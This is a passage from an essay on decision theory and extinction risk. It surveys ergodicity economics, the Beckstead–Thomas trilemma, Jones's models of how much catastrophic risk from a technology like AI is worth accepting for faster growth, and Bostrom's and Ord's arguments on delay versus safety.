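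Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026) show in *The Importance of Unlikely Events* how much the two approaches differ. They study a planner who maximises expected utility over a very long horizon. For most utility functions, the best plan depends on one or two unlikely mixtures of good and bad years. The crucial mixture has more good years than the typical one if the utility function is mildly curved, and fewer if it is strongly curved.

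In the table's 10% row, for example, most of the expected wealth comes from runs with around 560 wins, and only about one run in a thousand does that well. Eden and colleagues conclude that people who hope for extraordinary wealth make choices that almost surely disappoint, while people who fear ruin make choices that rule out extraordinary wealth. They take no position on whether people ought to choose this way, so their conclusion doesn't contradict Samuelson's point that someone who is content with those odds has made no error. But a planner who reports only the expected value of a long series of gambles leaves out what will probably happen.

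### One history or many

The physicist Ole Peters and his collaborators think economics went wrong at this point. Their programme, ergodicity economics, distinguishes the ensemble average, taken over many copies of a system at one moment, from the time average, taken over a long period for a single copy. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains that the two are equal in an ergodic system, but that real systems seldom justify the assumption of ergodicity. It fails when bets are repeated and the proceeds reinvested. After ten rounds, the 840 civilisations have an ensemble average of 1.22 Earths, but nearly all of them, followed through time, end with none.

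Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, replaces the expected payoff with the growth rate one player would experience over time. This gives Bernoulli's formula without a utility function, which Peters regards as arbitrary. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) claims more broadly that agents whose utility functions do not fit the dynamics they face will end up with less wealth than agents whose functions do. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) argues more provocatively that an ensemble average assumes an infinite number of parallel universes.

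Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, argues that the programme has produced few testable implications. That criticism matters if the theory is meant to explain how people behave. If it is meant as advice about what to choose, Samuelson's objection applies again. A single history of the Earth game almost certainly ends in ruin, but how much weight to give the rare history that doesn't is a question about values.

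The time average is also of little help with a transition that happens once. *Menger 1934 revisited* acknowledges that time averages are meaningful only if the system has time to explore the relevant range of outcomes. A civilisation that faces two or three dangerous transitions has no long run to average over. If each of its options carries some chance of total loss, the long-run growth rate is minus infinity for all of them, as with Kelly's logarithm.

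### The trilemma

If neither Kelly's nor Peters's approach can show which gambles to refuse, a different theory of value under risk might, but Beckstead and Thomas prove that every such theory has at least one of three unattractive features. They begin with a person on her deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives her ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them she holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and she dies that night.

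The three features are:

- **Recklessness:** for any sure benefit, however large, and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize is big enough to make the long shot better.
- **Timidity:** in some cases no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in the chance of getting it.
- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

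If a theory is not timid, a larger prize can always outweigh a slight cut in probability. Enough of these cuts will bring the probability down from certainty to any level above zero. If the theory is also transitive, the final long shot is better than the sure thing at the start, which makes the theory reckless.

Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value is reckless, and Bankman-Fried's answer puts him in this group. Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness leads people to prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff for sure. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he no longer knew the right framework when it came to infinity. A reckless person must also rank a version of the St Petersburg gamble above every one of its possible outcomes. Whatever she won, she would swap it for a new ticket, even though the ticket could only give her another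 of those outcomes.

The simplest way to be timid is to hold that value has a ceiling. The value of saving people on Earth then depends on how close the universe already is to that ceiling, so great happiness in remote galaxies could make saving them almost worthless. Dourado's question about aliens has some force for anyone with this view. Beckstead and Thomas describe a coin toss that gives 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Someone for whom 10^10 years was already close to the ceiling would refuse to raise the prize to 10^80 years if the misery on tails lasted one second longer.

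Someone who gives up transitivity can approve of every trade the devil offers and still prefer the first ticket to the last, but she still won't know when to stop trading.

Cowen's special weight on extinction could make him either reckless or timid. Suppose he counts the loss of civilisation as ten times worse than its ordinary value. He would then refuse to double the Earth at 51 to 49, but accept the same odds for a total of eleven Earths. He would even accept a 99.9% chance of extinction if success brought about 10,000 Earths. Any finite weight leaves him reckless if value has no ceiling. If no prize could persuade him, he is timid. His stated refusal is compatible with both positions, because he considered only a prize of twice the present value.

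Cowen could also decline to have a general theory. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post prompted by the trilemma, argues that people can rationally set formal decision theory aside when values are huge. After all, humans managed without it for most of their history. This is a reasonable response to the devil's offers, which nobody will ever receive. It is less satisfying for a government deciding on a real transition, because the government has to choose even though the value at stake is also huge.

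### An absolute ban on extinction risk

Someone who finds recklessness intolerable may want to give avoiding extinction lexical priority over everything else. Income, health and justice would then matter only when choosing between options with exactly the same chance of extinction. This rule is an extreme form of timidity, since no benefit can compensate for even the smallest extra risk of extinction.

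A rule against every option with a risk above zero would forbid everything, as would the strict reading of "sustainable". Requiring the option with the lowest risk is more workable, but other goods would then count only when options tied exactly on risk. Such ties would almost never occur, because almost every policy shifts the risk slightly. A new airport may help a pandemic to spread, and a scholarship may train a scientist who prevents a catastrophe or one who causes it. A government would have to reject a cure for cancer that raised the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. It would also have to keep moving money from schools to asteroid defence as long as another dollar reduced the risk at all.

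Such a government would not always be cautious about new technology either. If forgoing a transition carried a 20% risk of extinction and making it carried a 19.9% risk, the government would have to make the transition, even if that left the survivors destitute.

Ignoring any change in risk below some threshold, such as one in a million, would still let risks accumulate across policies. Ten thousand policies, each with a risk just under one in a million, would all pass separately but together carry a risk of about 1%. Beckstead and Thomas discuss a similar proposal, Nicolaus Bernoulli's 1714 suggestion that people treat very small probabilities as zero. They object that the verdict then depends on how finely someone divides up the possible outcomes, because a large probability can be split into many small ones.

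A limit on the total risk would close that loophole. But as Beckstead and Thomas point out for thresholds of this kind, lowering the risk becomes infinitely more important than raising expected value for choices close to the threshold.

### One transition or all of them

A society could accept a particular gamble despite these difficulties. Suppose a transition would double the value of the future at a 10% risk of ending civilisation, well below break-even. Each such transition raises expected value by 80%. A society that accepts one has a 90% chance of survival, but a society that accepts ten has only a 35% chance. If it accepts every one that comes along, its chance of survival falls towards zero as they continue.

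As with yearly hazards, such a policy is less deadly if the risks shrink fast enough from one transition to the next. Shrinking gains would also help, because they would give the society a reason to stop. In Jones's "Russian roulette" model, the society has such a reason once people are rich enough for survival to matter more than further consumption. A transition could also reduce future risk by removing later dangers. Cowen's game has none of these features, since every win doubles the prize again and leaves the next toss as deadly as the last.

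Assessing a single transition therefore requires knowing what the society will do if the transition succeeds. Suppose that success in the 10% gamble would set off five more gambles that nobody could stop, each with a 30% risk and a gain of only a tenth. The chance of surviving those five is 17%. The first transition alone has 1.8 times the expected value of holding back, but only 0.49 times once the later gambles are included. A society should accept the first gamble if it could refuse the later ones, but not otherwise.

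A society could instead set a budget for cumulative risk. To keep a 90% chance of surviving all future transitions, it could accept a total hazard of about 0.105, and ten transitions at 1% each would use up nearly all of that. Like any threshold, the budget treats risks just below and just above the limit very differently, and it is hard to keep to when the hazard rates are uncertain. But it would force the society to consider whether a modest gain now is worth giving up a larger one later.

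## How much risk faster growth in consumption can justify

Growth in consumption need not keep doubling the value at stake, as wins in Cowen's game do, because each doubling of consumption may do people less good than the one before. People also have more to lose by dying as their lives get better. Once a society is rich enough, more growth may therefore no longer justify the risk.

How soon that happens depends on γ, the curvature of utility. Most of the models use the same formula for the welfare a person gets from a year with consumption c:

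u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

The constant ū determines how much better it is to be alive than dead, since the utility of being dead is zero.

Suppose consumption starts at 1 and grows by 2% a year. With logarithmic utility, this exponential growth in consumption produces linear growth in welfare, so the second century adds only as much welfare as the first, although it adds seven times as much consumption. If γ is 2, the formula becomes ū − 1/c, and welfare approaches the ceiling ū. The first century of growth closes 86% of the gap between today's welfare and the ceiling, the second closes another 12%, and all later growth can add at most the last 2%. Welfare grows exponentially in the long run only if γ is below 1, and even then it grows more slowly than consumption.

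### The value of a year of life

The models express the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. Dividing by it converts the utility of a year into consumption, and dividing by c expresses the result as a multiple of c.

Jones's figure of about six for the United States comes from the value of a statistical life, the total a group of people would pay for a safety measure that prevents one expected death among them. A typical American estimate is $10 million for a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years, or $250,000 per year of life. Dividing that by yearly consumption of about $40,000 gives roughly six. If today's consumption is set to 1, a value of six means ū is 6 with logarithmic utility, 7 if γ is 2, and 6.5 if γ is 3.

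For small gambles, this number is nearly enough to calculate the rise in consumption needed. Each person's life is worth six times what they consume, so a 1% chance of extinction is an expected loss worth 6% of their consumption. Consumption has to rise permanently by a little over 6% to make up for it. The curvature of utility hardly matters for a gain of that size.

The choice of γ matters much more as people get richer. If consumption doubles, the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 6.7 times consumption with logarithmic utility (γ = 1), but from 6 to 13 times if γ is 2. Jones describes safety as a luxury good because people want to spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer.

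### Growth as Russian roulette

Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, asks how the theory of economic growth changes when new technologies can kill people as well as enrich them. The 2013 version of Jones's *Life and Growth* begins with the "Russian roulette" model. Each generation lives for one period and decides whether to do research. With probability π, the research causes a disaster that kills the generation. Otherwise it raises consumption by a proportion ḡ. A generation that does no research consumes what it inherited and faces no danger. Research is worth the risk when

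(1 − π) × u(c(1 + ḡ)) > u(c)

This is the break-even rule again. For small gains it is roughly the same as

ḡ > π/(1 − π) × v(c)

so the growth from research has to exceed the odds of disaster multiplied by the value of life. The growth and the odds stay the same from one generation to the next. But if γ is 1 or more, the value of life keeps rising relative to consumption, and research eventually stops being worthwhile. Growth then ends by choice.

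Suppose that each year of research raises consumption by 2% and carries a 0.1% chance of destroying the society. With the values of ū given above, a society with γ = 2 would stop the research after about 55 years, when consumption had nearly tripled and the cumulative risk was about 5%. A society with logarithmic utility would continue for about 700 years, until consumption was roughly a million times higher and the cumulative risk was about 50%.

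If γ is below 1, the value of life levels off relative to consumption, and research can go on forever. An early draft of *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2010) points out that if each disaster kills everyone, the economy grows exponentially until, with probability one, it ends. In one example, γ is ½ and each generation chooses its own speed of growth. The best choice for each generation multiplies consumption by five but carries a one-in-three chance of dying before old age. If everyone lives or dies together, the society has less than a 2% chance of lasting ten generations. The same equations also describe dangers such as lead paint and asbestos, which kill some people in every generation while the economy continues.

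Giving up research altogether is an extreme response. In Jones's fuller model, scientists can instead choose between working on ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. As the society gets richer, each life becomes more valuable, but there are fewer deaths left to prevent. If γ is large enough, the rising value of life outweighs the fall in preventable deaths, and more and more scientists and workers move into saving lives. Consumption keeps growing, but its long-run growth rate is between 33% and 79% of what is feasible across the parameter values Jones tries, with an average of 56%.

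This slowdown may not show up in GDP, which also counts life-saving goods. In one of Jones's simulations, GDP growth per person rises from 1.9% a year to 3.2% in the long run, while growth in consumption falls from 1.6% to 1.3%. A richer society may therefore choose slower growth in consumption without innovating less.

Jones finds some signs of such a shift. Health's share of American research spending rose from about 7% in 1960 to around 25% in 2007. Medical equipment and drugs rose from about 4% of US patents in 1963 to more than 13% in 1999. He acknowledges that health research may have followed a rise in health spending that had other causes. The trend is also weak evidence about how societies handle extinction risk, because people can't buy private protection against extinction the way they can buy medical treatment.

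### When to stop a dangerous boom

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers a technology that could make the economy grow far faster than ever before but could also kill everyone. His example is AI, although the arithmetic would be the same for any technology with these effects. The calculations below follow his November 2023 working paper.

Suppose that the technology makes consumption grow at rate g, with a hazard rate of δ a year. After T years of use, consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the probability of survival is e^(−δT). To keep the problem simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that survivors then consume c forever. Expected welfare is proportional to

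e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

One more year of use raises consumption by a proportion g, which adds g × u′(c) × c to utility. It also brings a further chance δ of losing everything, at a cost of δ × u(c). The society should stop when the two are equal:

g × u′(c) × c = δ × u(c)

Dividing both sides by δ × u′(c) × c gives the stopping rule:

v(c*) = g/δ

The society should use the technology until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the ratio of growth to risk. The level of consumption at that point is c*.

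In a lecture summarised by Markus' Academy (2023), Jones pointed out that neither the size of the population nor the discount rate appears in the rule. The discount rate drops out only because the higher consumption lasts as long as the society does.

If growth is 10% a year and the hazard is 1%, the ratio of growth to hazard is 10. The society should continue until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10.

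| γ | Value of a year of life | Consumption at the stopping point (today = 1) | Years of growth | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, consumption must grow 55-fold to raise the value of life from 6 to 10. If γ is 2, a 57% increase is enough.

If the hazard is 2% a year, the ratio is only 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so the society should never start. It should start only if the hazard is below about 1.7% a year. The curvature γ affects how long the society should continue but not whether it should start, because Jones gives all three versions the same value of life today.

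The best time to stop the boom is well before its expected value falls below that of never starting. With logarithmic utility, it would take about 95 years to reach that point, by which time the chance of extinction would be 61%. If γ is 2, it would take about ten years, with a risk of nearly 10%.

A 40-year boom, the best stopping point, raises consumption 55-fold, but with logarithmic utility it raises expected welfare by only about 12%, because a third of the possible futures are worth nothing. If the true hazard were 1.3% a year instead of 1%, a society that stuck to the 40-year plan would be worse off, in expectation, than if it had never begun. Jones calls his hazard rates "completely made up", so the one-in-three figure illustrates the trade-off but is no guide to how much danger anyone should accept from a particular technology.

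The value of life matters almost as much. An abstract on the page *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* reports a value-of-life factor averaging nearly 3 across countries since 1960. If the starting figure were 3 instead of the American 6, a society with logarithmic utility would continue for 70 years at a 1% hazard, accepting a 50% chance of extinction. It would also start at a 2% hazard, which it would not do with a figure of 6.

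### One gamble on faster growth

A society may not be able to stop partway, so Jones considers a one-time risk that comes when it adopts the technology. If people survive, consumption grows at 10% a year forever instead of 2%.

For example, when γ = 2, utility in any year is 7 − 1/c, where 1/c is the shortfall from the ceiling of 7. Jones reduces the weight on later welfare by 2% a year, 1% for mortality and 1% for discounting, after allowing for births. Utility at the ceiling would therefore total 7/0.02 = 350 over all time. On the slower path, the shortfall starts at 1, shrinks by 2% a year as consumption grows, and loses another 2% a year in weight, so it adds up to 1/0.04 = 25. On the fast path, it shrinks by 10% a year and adds up to 1/0.12, or about 8.3. Total utility is 325 on the slower path and about 341.7 on the fast path, so the break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

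Jones then considers consumption becoming infinite at once, an extreme version of what some writers call a singularity. This removes the shortfall but raises total welfare only to 350, so the break-even risk is 7.1%. Ordinary growth already provides 93% of that welfare, because it will make people rich within a few generations.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
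|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 1.01, utility still has a ceiling, but it is nearly 18 times today's level, so infinite consumption is worth a 93% risk of extinction. If γ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and a society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that most economists concentrate on values above 1. But it is circular to reject low values of γ because they justify dangerous gambles and then use higher values to show that the gambles are bad, so the case for a high γ needs independent evidence.

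### Longer lives

The last two columns of the table show the case where the technology also halves mortality, from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With 10% growth, this raises the break-even risk from 4.9% to 29% for γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% for γ = 3.

Extra years of life do not have diminishing returns the way extra consumption does. Someone with three televisions gets little from a fourth, but another year of a good life is worth about as much as the year before it. Jones points out that lower mortality and extinction risk can both be measured in deaths, prevented or caused. The lecture summary calls this a trade of "lives vs lives". The comparison assumes that a death from extinction is no worse than any other death.

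Most of the increase comes directly from the lower death rate. Halving mortality cuts the discount rate on later welfare from 2% to 1.5% a year, so one unit of welfare every year adds up to about 67 over all time instead of 50. That gain of a third justifies a risk of 25% on its own. If γ is 2 and consumption grows at only 2% a year, halving mortality still justifies a risk of about 26%, and raising growth to 10% adds only three percentage points. Jones also keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths mean a larger population, and his total includes the welfare of the extra people. With very little discounting, the break-even risk can exceed 90%, a result that Ord found surprising.

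These figures assume that the whole improvement in health comes from the dangerous technology. If ordinary medical research could also halve mortality, the dangerous path would offer only faster growth in consumption, and its break-even risk for γ = 2 would fall back to about 4%. *Life and Growth* gives a reason to take this possibility seriously, because in its model a rich society moves its scientists into saving lives. If ordinary research took longer, the dangerous technology would keep some of its health advantage, since many people would die before the slower benefits arrived.

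Jones's revision notes record that in April 2024, before publication, he rebuilt this part of the model to add up people's lifetime utility explicitly. His later summaries give somewhat different numbers. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), says that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) summarises the published findings as 33% with logarithmic utility, 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3, and about 25% if mortality halves. The working paper's 4.9% for γ = 2 does not fit that summary, so it is best not to treat it as the published figure. Both the working paper and the 2025 summary show a sharp drop in acceptable risk between logarithmic utility and γ = 2, and a large effect from longer lives.

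### Dourado's gamble again

Dourado's bet on tripling the world's wealth has a break-even risk of about 15% with logarithmic utility. If γ is 2, tripling consumption raises yearly welfare only from 6 to 6.67, and the break-even risk falls to 10%.

These figures compare a single year, or two societies that never grow again. If both would otherwise keep growing at 2% a year, the extra wealth matters less, because people on the slower path will eventually be well off too. With Jones's discounting, the break-even risk falls to about 14% under logarithmic utility and 4.9% if γ is 2. The break-even risk for growth of 10% a year forever is also 4.9% if γ is 2, so when returns diminish this fast, permanently raising growth from 2% to 10% is worth no more than tripling everyone's consumption once.

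Dourado could try to defend the bet by assuming a larger gain in consumption. With logarithmic utility, a 50% risk would break even if success made people about 400 times richer, assuming no further growth in either case. If γ is 2, utility can rise only from 6 to 7, so even unlimited consumption cannot justify a risk above one in seven. If γ is 3, the limit is one in thirteen.

### How fast do returns diminish?

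In *Life and Growth*, Jones reports that studies of asset prices and labour supply tend to put γ above 1, and often above 1.5. Other economists estimate γ from how readily people postpone consumption when interest rates rise. In the standard formula, a strong response means a low γ. Most of the studies Jones cites find a weak response, but Vissing-Jorgensen and Attanasio, and Gruber in a separate study, found one strong enough to suggest that γ is below 1.

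Economists can also estimate γ from how the value of life changes with income. If γ is 2, people who become 10% richer should value their lives roughly 20% more. Costa and Kahn, and Hammitt, Liu and Liu, found that over time this value rose about twice as fast as income, which fits a γ of around 2. Viscusi and Aldy compared many separate studies and found that it rose more slowly than income, which would suggest a γ below 1. Jones admits that direct evidence on the question is surprisingly scarce.

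*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post, takes 1.5 as a typical measured value of γ. At that value, the working paper's formula gives a break-even risk of about 10% for growth of 10% a year, and 17% for infinite consumption. Both are more than twice the figures for γ = 2. The plausible range of γ is wide enough to change the decision, because a 7% risk would be worth taking for 10% growth if γ were 1.5, but not if it were 2.

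These estimates come from choices about jobs, savings and safety that people make at ordinary incomes, but the calculations apply them to people 55 times richer or to infinite consumption. A formula can fit today's choices well and still be wrong about whether utility has a ceiling. New goods might keep consumption valuable for longer than the formula predicts, as medicine and air travel once did. People may also turn down gambles for reasons other than diminishing returns, such as a dislike of losses, which would make estimates of γ too high.

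These doubts matter less when the gain is modest. A technology that would make everyone permanently 10% richer justifies a risk of about 1.5% whether γ is 1 or 2. The disagreement about curvature changes the answer much only when the promised gains are enormous, as they are in most arguments for taking an extinction risk.

### Rich and poor

Because the value of life rises with consumption, people with different incomes can reach opposite conclusions about the same technology. The table applies Jones's stopping rule to three people in the same society and shows the highest yearly hazard at which each would want to begin a boom of 10% growth.

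| Yearly consumption | Logarithmic utility | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| $40,000 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $80,000 | 1.5% | 0.8% |

With logarithmic utility, the three people would accept nearly the same hazard. If γ is 2, the poorest would accept five times the hazard that the richest would. At a hazard of 1% a year, only the two poorer people would want to go ahead. They can't each have their way, because they all face the same risk of extinction.

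Jones told SIEPR that poor countries might tolerate more risk than rich ones, because an extra thousand dollars matters more to someone who has little. But the table assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If the gains went mainly to the owners of the new technology, a poor person might bear the full risk and gain almost nothing. On these calculations, someone whose consumption and life expectancy would not improve has no reason to accept any risk.

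Jones suggests that the entrepreneurs who build the technology may be unusually tolerant of risk, and so might take gambles that the average person would refuse. In the models, this means a lower γ. An entrepreneur with logarithmic utility would accept the 1% hazard for 40 years, while customers with γ = 2 and the same starting consumption would want to stop before the fifth year.

The calculations are least reliable for the world's poorest people. With γ = 2 and Jones's American figures, utility is zero at a seventh of US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Many people live on less than that, so the formula implies that their lives are worse than death. Jones notes that a year of life cannot sensibly be worth less than the consumption it contains, since people would give up their consumption in order to be alive to consume. The formula breaks that condition below about $11,400 a year with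 γ = 2, but only below about $270 with logarithmic utility. It therefore supports the idea that somewhat poorer people would accept more risk, but it cannot be used to estimate how much risk the very poor would accept.

### Setting death at zero

Jones gives death a utility of zero and calls this a free normalisation. He could have chosen any other number and shifted the utility of living by the same amount, because only the gap between the two affects the decision. He still needs the constant ū, because without it the formula can rank death above even the richest life. If γ is 2, for example, utility without ū is −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption. The substantive assumption is the size of the gap, which Jones takes from what people pay to protect themselves.

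The amount people pay for their own safety may not reflect everything they would lose through extinction. Someone who buys a safer car expects her family, friends and country to carry on even if she dies in a crash. The models count the years of life that everyone, including people not yet born, would lose, but they give no extra weight to losing everybody at once or to the end of projects that outlast individual lives.

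Even a moderate extra loss from extinction would change the results. Suppose that people consider extinction as far below zero as their present lives are above it. The loss from extinction is then 12 times yearly consumption instead of 6. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly hazard, the ratio of growth to risk is 10, which is below 12, so a society with logarithmic utility should never start the boom that Jones would have it continue for 40 years. The break-even risk in Dourado's bet would fall from 15% to about 8% with logarithmic utility, and from 10% to about 5% if γ is 2.

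## What a faster path gains and what extinction loses

Jones discounts later welfare by 2% a year when calculating the break-even risks for a one-time gamble on faster growth. At that rate, the next two centuries account for 98% of the value of a steady stream of welfare. A society that cared more about its distant descendants would use a lower rate, but it could accept either more or less risk, depending on whether utility has a ceiling, how long growth can continue, and how long civilisation is likely to last.

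### How patience changes the answer

With logarithmic utility, growth at rate g adds g to each person's yearly welfare every year. If welfare today is u₀ and the discount rate is r, the value of the whole future is

V = u₀/r + g/r²

The first term is the value of staying at today's level forever, and the second is the value of growth. One year's growth raises welfare by g in every later year, which is worth g/r in the year the growth happens. A new rise begins every year, so adding up their present values divides by r again, giving g/r².

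With u₀ = 6 and r = 2%, the future is worth 300 + 50 = 350 if growth is 2% a year, and 300 + 250 = 550 if growth is 10%. The break-even risk is 1 − 350/550, or 36%. If r is 0.1%, the two values are 26,000 and 106,000, and the break-even risk is 75%. As r approaches zero, growth accounts for nearly all the value, so the value of the faster path approaches five times that of the slower one, and the break-even risk approaches 80%.

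If γ is 2, the value of the future is 7/r − 1/(r + g), and the same fall in the discount rate has the opposite effect.

| Discount rate | Break-even risk, logarithmic utility | Break-even risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 3.5% |
| 0.1% | 75% | 0.5% |
| Approaching zero | 80% | 0% |

With logarithmic utility, the gap in yearly welfare between the two paths keeps growing. After a century, welfare is 8 on the slower path and 16 on the faster one, and after a thousand years it is 26 and 106. A patient society gives more weight to later years, when the faster path is furthest ahead.

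If γ is 2, the slower path catches up, with welfare reaching 6.98 after two centuries against a ceiling of 7. Even with no discounting, the faster path's lead adds up to only 40 units over all time, less than six years of life at the ceiling. Extinction would remove nearly 7 units in every later year. The more weight those years get, the smaller the faster path's lead is relative to the loss from extinction.

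Jones shows that if the transition makes consumption infinite at once, the break-even risk also falls to zero as the discount rate does, for any γ above 1. But the fall can be very slow. If γ is 1.01, his formula still gives a break-even risk of 47% at a discount rate of 0.02% a year.

### The exception for longer lives

Jones also finds a case in which a lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk even though utility has a ceiling. In the table, the transition makes consumption infinite. The baseline columns use the 2% discount rate, and the others use 0.55%.

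| γ | Baseline | Less discounting | Baseline, mortality halved | Less discounting, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

Lower discounting reduces the break-even risk if mortality doesn't change, but if mortality halves, it raises the break-even risk to more than 90%, whatever the value of γ.

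Most of this comes from the permanent extra half a percentage point of annual population growth that Jones's constant birth rate implies. This lowers the effective discount rate from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes a steady stream of welfare per person 11 times as valuable. That gain alone justifies a 91% risk.

After a thousand years, the healthier society would have about 150 times as many people as the other. Jones says the result does not depend on such growth, and points to his example of doubling everyone's lifespan with a fixed number of births. But that example also doubles the population. If the Earth could support only a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births. One life of 200 years would replace two lives of 100, and the total number of years lived would stay the same. Someone who simply adds up welfare would then accept only the risk that the gain in consumption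 justifies.

### When growth levels off

Growth in consumption has limits too. At 2% a year for 8,200 years, output would multiply by more than 10^70. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, at about ten trillion. If an economy covered all of them, each star would have to support about 10^57 times Earth's current output. People might find ways to get more value from the same matter, but a factor that large makes even ten thousand years of 2% growth hard to believe.

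If growth has a limit, the faster path only gets an economy there sooner. At 10% a year, it would reach the same 10^70 in about 1,700 years, about 6,500 years earlier than at 2%, and then stop growing. With logarithmic utility, no discounting and a future of a million years, the break-even risk for moving from 2% to 10% growth is about 0.3%, compared with 80% when growth could go on forever.

A simple rule covers cases like this. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, treats the value of the future as the area under a curve, so that it equals the length of the future multiplied by its average value per year. Suppose that both paths lead to the same plateau, where each year is worth v, and that the faster path gets there D years sooner. It gains at most D × v, because the years it improves already had some value. If the future lasts T years and most of them are on the plateau, the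 total at stake is about T × v. The break-even risk is therefore at most about

D/T

Reaching the plateau a century sooner in a million-year future justifies an extinction risk of at most 0.01%. A transition that permanently raises the plateau could justify a larger risk, because its benefits last as long as the future does.

| Length of the future | Plateau 100 years sooner | Plateau 1% higher |
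|---|---|---|
| 800 years | up to 12.5% | about 1% |
| 1 million years | up to 0.01% | about 1% |
| 1 billion years | up to 0.00001% | about 1% |

A typical species lasts roughly a million years, according to Ord, and humans have existed for about 300,000. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion more years.

If humanity could have a long future, getting rich sooner justifies almost no risk of extinction. An advocate of a dangerous transition has to show that people would otherwise never be as well off. That is a much stronger claim, because it means no safer route would lead to the same technology or institutions, even thousands of years later.

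### Bostrom's exchange rate

*Astronomical Waste* opens with an apparent case for speed. Stars burn fuel whether or not anyone uses their energy, so every delay in settling space wastes resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. Bostrom estimates that an advanced civilisation could use a star to perform 10^42 operations a second. If simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations a second, the Virgo Supercluster could support 10^38 lives at once, and each second of delay loses about 10^29 potential lives. He also gives a biological estimate for readers who doubt that a simulated mind would have experiences. With ten billion people around each star, each second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

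A technology that brought space settlement forward by a single second would do more good than any ordinary charitable project. Bostrom nevertheless concludes that a utilitarian should put safety first, because galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could delay settlement only by years or decades. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

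This is the D/T rule in reverse. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years. The number of lives cancels out, because a larger civilisation loses proportionally more from both delay and extinction. Someone who thinks Bostrom overestimated the future population a trillionfold should still accept his exchange rate if they agree with him about how long the future could last.

He goes further and says that even the slightest effect on the chance of eventual settlement outweighs any effect on its timing. Taken literally, that is too strong. In a billion-year future, a ten-year delay is as bad as a one-in-100-million chance of losing everything, so a ten-year precaution that reduced the risk by less than that would not be worth the wait. Few people could measure a risk that small, though, so the exception makes little practical difference.

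Discounting matters much more. If a delay only postpones the whole future, cutting risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of ten years at a discount rate of 0.1% a year, but only six months at 2%. Bostrom's exchange rate applies to total welfare. People alive now might die before a delayed future arrives, and he accepts that anyone concerned mainly with them would have to balance speed against safety.

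### Whether progress brings the end closer

The D/T rule assumes that a faster path doesn't change when the future ends. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord considers what happens if it does. He imagines a burst of progress that puts science, the economy, institutions and moral norms permanently one year ahead of where they would have been.

Suppose a burst of progress brings every later stage of development forward by a year. If humanity will end on a fixed date, perhaps because of an asteroid or the death of the sun, the burst replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final quality, which is a gain if life has improved by then. But the end may instead come at a certain stage of progress. For example, a future invention might be so destructive and so easy to make that extinction soon follows. The burst would then bring extinction forward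 by a year too. People would live through the same sequence of years without the first one, so the total value of those years would be lower.

The break-even chance is easy to work out. Let q be the probability that the end has a fixed date. The burst always removes a year at today's welfare, u₀, and with probability q it adds a year at the final welfare, u_T. It is worthwhile if

q > u₀/u_T

Suppose consumption grows at 2% a year for 1,000 years. With logarithmic utility, yearly welfare rises from 6 to 26, and advancing progress is good if the chance of a fixed end is above 23%. If γ is 2, welfare rises only from 6 to 7, and the chance has to be above 86%. Before trying to speed up progress, a society with steeply diminishing returns to consumption should therefore want to be fairly sure that its own inventions will not destroy it.

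Ord does not say which kind of ending is more likely, and he stresses that he is not arguing against progress. He objects that people who argue for speeding it up seldom address the question. Economic models usually avoid it by assuming that progress lasts forever, so there is always a better year to bring forward and the missing year never appears in the total. The formula for V at the start of this section makes the same assumption.

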